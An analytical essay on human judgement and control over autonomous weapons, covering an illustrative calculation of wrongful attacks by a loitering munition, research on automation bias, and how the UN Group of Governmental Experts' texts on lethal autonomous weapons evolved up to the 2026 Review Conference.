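### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, a commander sends a loitering munition to search a district for military trucks. The munition circles over the district until its sensors find a target, and it carries several small warheads, so it can attack more than once. It will encounter 400 civilian vehicles, and its software mistakes 0.5% of them for military trucks. If it attacks every match, the expected number of attacks on civilian vehicles is 400 × 0.005 = 2.

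The commander could reduce the search area to a tenth, assign a supervisor who stops 80% of the errors, or do both.

| Measure | Civilian vehicles met | Share of errors not stopped | Expected wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 100% | 2 |
| Smaller area | 40 | 100% | 0.2 |
| Supervisor | 400 | 20% | 0.4 |
| Both | 40 | 20% | 0.04 |

With both measures, the commander should expect about one wrongful attack in 25 such missions. The calculation assumes that traffic is spread evenly over the district and that the supervisor performs equally well in either area.

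This is the practical case for the words "various stages" in principle (c). The commander reduces the number of vehicles before launch, and the supervisor reduces the share of errors that lead to an attack. These measures affect different factors, so their benefits multiply. Engineers could lower the remaining factor, the 0.5%, by designing a stricter target profile. The example also supports the principle's reference to "operational context". The figure of 400 is specific to the district, and the same munition would encounter no civilian vehicles over an empty desert.

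Now suppose that an hour after launch the police close a main road and divert all 400 vehicles through the smaller area. The expected number of wrongful attacks rises from 0.2 to 2 without a supervisor, and from 0.04 to 0.4 with one. The commander's estimate, which was sound at launch, is now too low by a factor of ten. The error rate could also change if the diverted traffic includes many lorries that resemble army trucks.

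None of these figures determines whether the attack is lawful, because IHL sets no permitted number of mistakes. Lawfulness depends on whether the attackers took feasible precautions and whether the harm they expected was proportionate. A commander who accepts 0.04 may break the law if the attack could have waited two hours, without disadvantage, for a curfew to empty the streets. But accepting 0.4 may be lawful if the trucks are about to shell a town and no better weapon is available. The figures also count attacks, not victims, so they don't reflect how many more people could be harmed if one of the vehicles is a bus.

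### How well do people supervise machines?

The 80% is the least certain number in the example. A supervisor may accept the machine's errors (automation bias) or reject correct information from it (algorithm aversion).

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friend from foe, and also to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Soldiers were operating the batteries, but their presence was not enough to prevent either accident.

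People can also make deadly mistakes by rejecting correct information from a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule that only gave people the final decision would not have prevented the attack.

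In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to such advice in an online experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they completed ten test rounds, each lasting seven or ten seconds, with some features hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

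Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated probability of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more and fell to 16% for those with the most. This suggests that a little familiarity with AI makes people rely on it more, while a lot makes them more careful. But these figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on advice better than they measure bias.

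Kahn and colleagues (2026) address this problem by separating correct advice from wrong advice. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

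The cadets did no better at accepting good advice. The paper reports that they rejected correct recommendations in 44.4% of rounds, against 45.1% for the public. These figures probably overstate the distrust. The counts behind them roughly match the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change.

The result suggests that training may help, although the experiment can't show that training caused the difference. It is also weak evidence about how people would supervise a weapon, because the cadets completed a survey of about 12 minutes, with no fatigue and no lives at stake. The design could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. These errors are the main danger for someone supervising an autonomous munition, because that person has to notice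 mistakes the software has not flagged.

The algorithm in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, whereas the munition in the example misidentifies one civilian vehicle in 200. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate. More accurate software could therefore make supervisors less likely to catch the errors that remain.

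Planners rely on software too, so moving the human decision to before launch does not avoid the problem. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used an AI system called Maven to give commanders, in minutes, information that used to take hours or days. A commander who accepts a wrong map of civilian traffic from such a system will choose the wrong search area, even if that area is small.

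### Before launch or during the attack?

The anti-tank munition from the 2018 discussions is the best precedent for the view that decisions before launch can be enough. Once a person has chosen the area, two submunitions use heat and radar sensors to scan for vehicles, each covering a circle 200 metres across. They fire if they detect a target and otherwise destroy themselves. Nobody can abort the attack once they are released. By 2018 the weapon had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states.

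The United States' *Human Machine Interaction in the Development Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) makes the argument in more general terms. It says that nothing requires the machine itself to be able to assess whether a target is a military objective. On this view, the people who use the weapon can meet their legal duties through earlier decisions. The GGE left room for this in 2018, when it concluded that human responsibility could extend to intervening in a weapon's operation, but only "to the extent possible or feasible".

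The ICRC wants more, and in its 2019 paper it described supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate a weapon as "absolute minimum requirements". It added that even these would not solve every problem, partly because of the "moral buffer", the distance people may feel from a decision when a machine stands between them and the result. The ICRC doubted that autonomous weapons could comply with IHL except in the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments.

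The duty to cancel or suspend an attack gives the ICRC's position some legal support. If nobody can see what the weapon is about to hit, nothing can "become apparent" to trigger the duty, and a commander could avoid it by not looking. A loitering munition may search for hours, so the facts its commander checked may no longer be true when it strikes. Artillery shells cannot be recalled either, and nobody thinks that makes them unlawful, but they usually land within a minute or two.

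The dispute depends partly on what counts as an attack. Acheson reports the ICRC's view that IHL requires people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks to make certain judgements "when launching an attack". Suppose a munition flies for six hours and destroys three trucks in different villages. If this is a single attack, one judgement at launch might cover it, but if it is three attacks, a person arguably has to make a judgement about each. Japan took an intermediate position in 2018, accepting that a machine could select targets as long as a person initiated the attack.

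Existing law best supports the view that decisions before launch can suffice if the commander has good reason to expect that the facts behind them will hold until the strike. A munition that searches a small area of open country for a few moments meets this condition, but one that searches a town all afternoon does not. Launching the latter without any means of intervention would be hard to reconcile with the duty to take feasible precautions, at least if the commander could have used a supervised weapon instead.

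Armed forces raise the serious objection that an enemy can jam the supervisor's radio link. Autonomy appeals to them partly because it lets a weapon work without one. Engineers could make the weapon hold fire whenever it loses contact, but then the enemy could disable it by jamming. They could instead let it continue briefly within a small area, but this protects civilians only as long as conditions there stay the same. Either choice would fit the wording of principle (c). But a state that takes the "operational context" seriously would have to consider how quickly that context might change, as well as what it was at launch.

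## How did the dispute over human control shape later texts?

Four governments kept the word "control" out of principle (c) in 2019, but it returned in the GGE's 2023 report and became central to the report the group adopted in September 2026. States that opposed a separate duty of human control accepted references to control as a means of complying with existing law. In return, the group dropped several concrete safeguards from the drafts.

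### From the 2020 commentaries to the 2023 report

In 2020 the GGE's chair, the Latvian ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš, asked governments for commentaries on how to put the eleven principles into practice. These were national papers, so they could interpret principle (c) but not amend it.

The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) includes conclusions on the human role that cover state responsibility and the duty of people who plan and conduct attacks to comply with IHL. Unlike (c), the report identifies the people whose conduct matters most, but it does not specify how much control they need.

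In its 2023 report, CCW/GGE.1/2023/2, the group agreed that compliance with international law requires "control" over these weapons, but left out the word "human". Digital Watch summarises the report's short list of measures: when necessary, states should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of the operation, and they should train operators. The list made the "various forms" of interaction in (c) somewhat more specific, but the words "when necessary" let each state decide when to apply the measures.

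### The rolling text

Later in 2023 the parties gave the GGE a three-year mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Its new chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a single draft that he revised after each round of talks. The draft's main compromise was the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It combined "judgement", which the United States preferred, with "control", which most other states wanted. "Context-appropriate" let the amount of either vary with the circumstances, much as "operational context" does in (c). Delegations were still debating what the phrase meant in September 2025, when 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

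In the December 2025 version, published by the GGE on LAWS, such judgement and control serve to bring both the use and the effects of a weapon into line with the law. States "should" ensure them through five measures:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations
- limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects
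- no significant change to the mission parameters by the system itself without human intervention
- timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon disables or destroys itself
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects

A separate clause extended the phrase to the weapon's whole life cycle, as (c) does for interaction.

The next version, dated 5 June 2026, became the draft final report in July. Its key sentence, as China quoted it in September, called for "human judgement and control" without "context-appropriate". Context had moved to a separate paragraph, and the draft now stated that "human judgement and control" does not necessarily mean constant direct human control. The June draft also required the weapon itself to be predictable, reliable and traceable. The December version did not mention these qualities, and Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations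 Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that observers raised the omission in January.

### Judgement, control and the order of the words

Pakistan gave the clearest explanation of why the phrase needs both "judgement" and "control". On 1 September, it said that judgement determines what IHL requires and that control makes that judgement effective, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that is not an official record.

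If a commander decides that a strike on an airfield is lawful only until civilian workers arrive at six in the morning, that decision is a judgement. A timer that ends the mission at six is a form of control, and so is a radio link through which the commander can end it sooner. Without either, the weapon could still attack at seven, even if the commander's judgement is sound.

In August the Chair had suggested changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", so that "human" applied only to judgement. Pakistan objected that this could be read to mean that "a machine could control itself". Sri Lanka added that it would be harder to hold a commander criminally liable if control became a purely technical exercise. China and Panama also preferred the original order. Norway already considered the original phrase a major concession, and Belgium recalled that it had first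 asked for meaningful human control.

Israel supported the change because the old phrase, read as a single concept, suggested that people must control the weapon continuously while it operates. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs, but that the judgement must stay human. Japan and Australia also supported the change.

Pakistan's fear was reasonable. Finland, which was prepared to accept the reversal, told the same meeting that a weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could abort an attack at any point. Such a function might well save civilians, but if it counts as control, a state could cite it as proof of control over an attack that no person could stop.

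The next sentence of the Chair's draft, which had larger practical consequences, allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects that using the weapon would comply with IHL. Pakistan thought the word "provided" made this determination a substitute for control. A state could satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway pointed out that Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians, which means reassessing an attack as circumstances change.

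Ireland proposed that people must also keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore called this impossible for air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Finland noted that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway replied that the proposal did not require constant control, only that when the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that time. This answers Singapore's objection, because nobody has to make a fresh judgement in the last two seconds before an interception. But "throughout" can easily be read as requiring constant control. Israel rejected even the Chair's milder version, saying that IHL does not require a human determination at all.

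The ICRC took a position between these views. It agreed that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, but held that IHL does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

### What the group adopted

The GGE adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September. The following week, delegations described the result at a preparatory meeting for the convention's review conference, recorded in another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Pakistan and its allies had lost the argument over the phrase, and most speakers used the new word order, "control and human judgement". The text still attributes control to people. France said the report reaffirms that humans exercise control over these systems, and Italy said they may do so directly or indirectly.

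The legal standard changed too. Principle (c) refers to "applicable international law, in particular IHL", and the Chair's August draft used the same words. Israel feared they would bring in obligations from other areas of law. The United States proposed "international law applicable in armed conflict" instead, and the Chair and Brazil later used that phrase to describe the adopted text. Norway thought the two phrases meant much the same. In war they probably do, since human rights law can also apply in armed conflict. But the new wording does not cover peacetime policing, which principle (c) could.

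The report also revises the working description of the weapons. The legal scholar Aurel Sari writes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that paragraph 25 refers to weapons and components "operating together", where earlier drafts had required them to be functionally integrated. Sari points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, the combination may change from one attack to the next. This complicates the assessment of the "weapons system as a whole" that (c) requires, because its components may not be known in advance.

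### The safeguards that dropped out

The report omits several provisions from the June draft. The table compares the three texts. Its last two columns are based mainly on what delegations said about them.

| Provision | December 2025 | June 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the number of engagements | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human approval for changes to mission parameters | Yes | Yes | No |
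| Predictability, reliability and traceability | No | Yes | No |
| Legal review after modifications | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rule against making or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Yes | Yes | No |

Brazil told the preparatory meeting that predictability, reliability and traceability had been in every earlier version of the rolling text, but the December version shows this was not quite right.

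A limit on engagements caps how many times a weapon may attack before someone must authorise it again. The Chair left it out of his August suggestions, and Denmark welcomed the deletion. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted it back. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered the point but thought commanders needed something more concrete. Norway's case is strong for a munition with several warheads, because a cap of one attack would stop the weapon from repeating a mistake. China also had doubts about the broader limits and suggested keeping only the reference to types of target.

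**Mission parameters.** The draft would have prevented a weapon from substantially changing its own mission unless a person made or authorised the change. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep this clause. Belgium wanted the clause tightened because an employee of the manufacturer could otherwise approve a change during an operation. Israel replied that a system may lawfully update itself within limits fixed in advance, and China feared that the clause would lead to constant human control. The United States objected on practical and legal grounds. Israel proposed forbidding only changes that would violate IHL. This would allow a weapon to replace the target area its commander had assessed with one that nobody had assessed, as long as the resulting attack was lawful.

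Pakistan defended the terms "predictability" and related qualities on 2 September, according to another United Nations transcript. It argued that without these qualities people could neither judge an attack by its anticipated effects nor hold anyone accountable afterwards. Russia said the concepts were unclear and offered to work on definitions. This complaint is partly justified, because engineers use these words in several technical senses, but removing the words does not remove the underlying problem. The Chair said the adopted measures still rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances.

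The other deletions involved similar disagreements. Russia considered a special clause on reviewing modified weapons unnecessary because the general duty of legal review already covered them. Pakistan thought it mattered more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. The United States called the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects unclear and said existing prohibitions already covered them. The rule against manufacture was dropped from a revised draft on 3 September. Cuba and Chile were concerned about its removal, according to the United Nations transcript for that day, and New Zealand thought the group could have kept its substance in less prescriptive language. On ethics, the United Arab Emirates was flexible but did not want ethical considerations to create additional legal duties.

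Delegations also disagreed about whether the remaining measures were obligations or examples. The ICRC regarded the measures in the draft as a minimum that always applies, even though the details vary. Israel, Canada and Australia would accept them only as options. The United States thought the IHL rules on attacks always require a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures to limit harm to civilians. It thought other steps, such as intervening in an attack or deactivating the weapon, should apply only "to the extent feasible". The US position is more demanding than (c), which does not require any particular form of interaction, but it would still permit a weapon that nobody can recall, if recall is not feasible.

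### How governments read the result

Türkiye stated its interpretation a few hours before the adoption, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. It understood "control and human judgement" to create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and to require no constant direct human control. It read "must" in the text as reflecting only obligations that each state already has. That reading matters because Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the source of the duty to review new weapons. Türkiye also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

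Russia welcomed the report but saw no need for new restrictions. After seven years of drafting, it repeated its 2019 position that human control is important but that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves.

Austria said the outcome was well below its expectations and blamed a few delegations for proposing fundamental changes at the last minute. It still considered the elements a solid basis and wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol. The United States spoke of "tremendous progress" on the human element and asked for more time to work on how existing IHL applies.

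The ICRC valued the report's affirmation that people must retain control and judgement in the use of force. It regretted that the report mostly recalls general rules and gives developers and users little operational guidance, and called this "a missed opportunity" but "far from a dead end". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly concludes that the report does not fully reflect the progress made in the talks but is a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

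India made the most direct link to the eleven Guiding Principles of 2019, saying that the new elements "build upon and concretize" them. It proposed that the group also discuss how states were implementing both at home, which would in effect continue the 2020 exercise. The elements also have a similar legal status to the principles. The GGE recommended that the parties endorse them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", the same reservation that states had attached to the principles.

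### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia held up the agenda on the first day. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* announced that 98 states favoured binding rules. Their number made little difference under the consensus rule. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that the 128 parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban.

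The parties settled on a two-year mandate for the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", building on the September elements. Løvold reports that the instrument's content and legal status remain open, and that states could still delay its adoption as a protocol at a later meeting. According to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), published by the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, drafting will continue until 2028, and the parties left the experts to recommend whether the text should be binding.

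The new mandate is for an instrument, whereas the previous one was only for elements of one, so Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, was too harsh in calling the result "an empty agreement". But Austria had warned in September that another mandate without a clear aim would not resolve the outstanding issues, and a text with no agreed legal form comes close to what it feared. Supporters of the lost safeguards can propose them again when the GGE meets in March and August 2027, but the governments that rejected them will have to consent.
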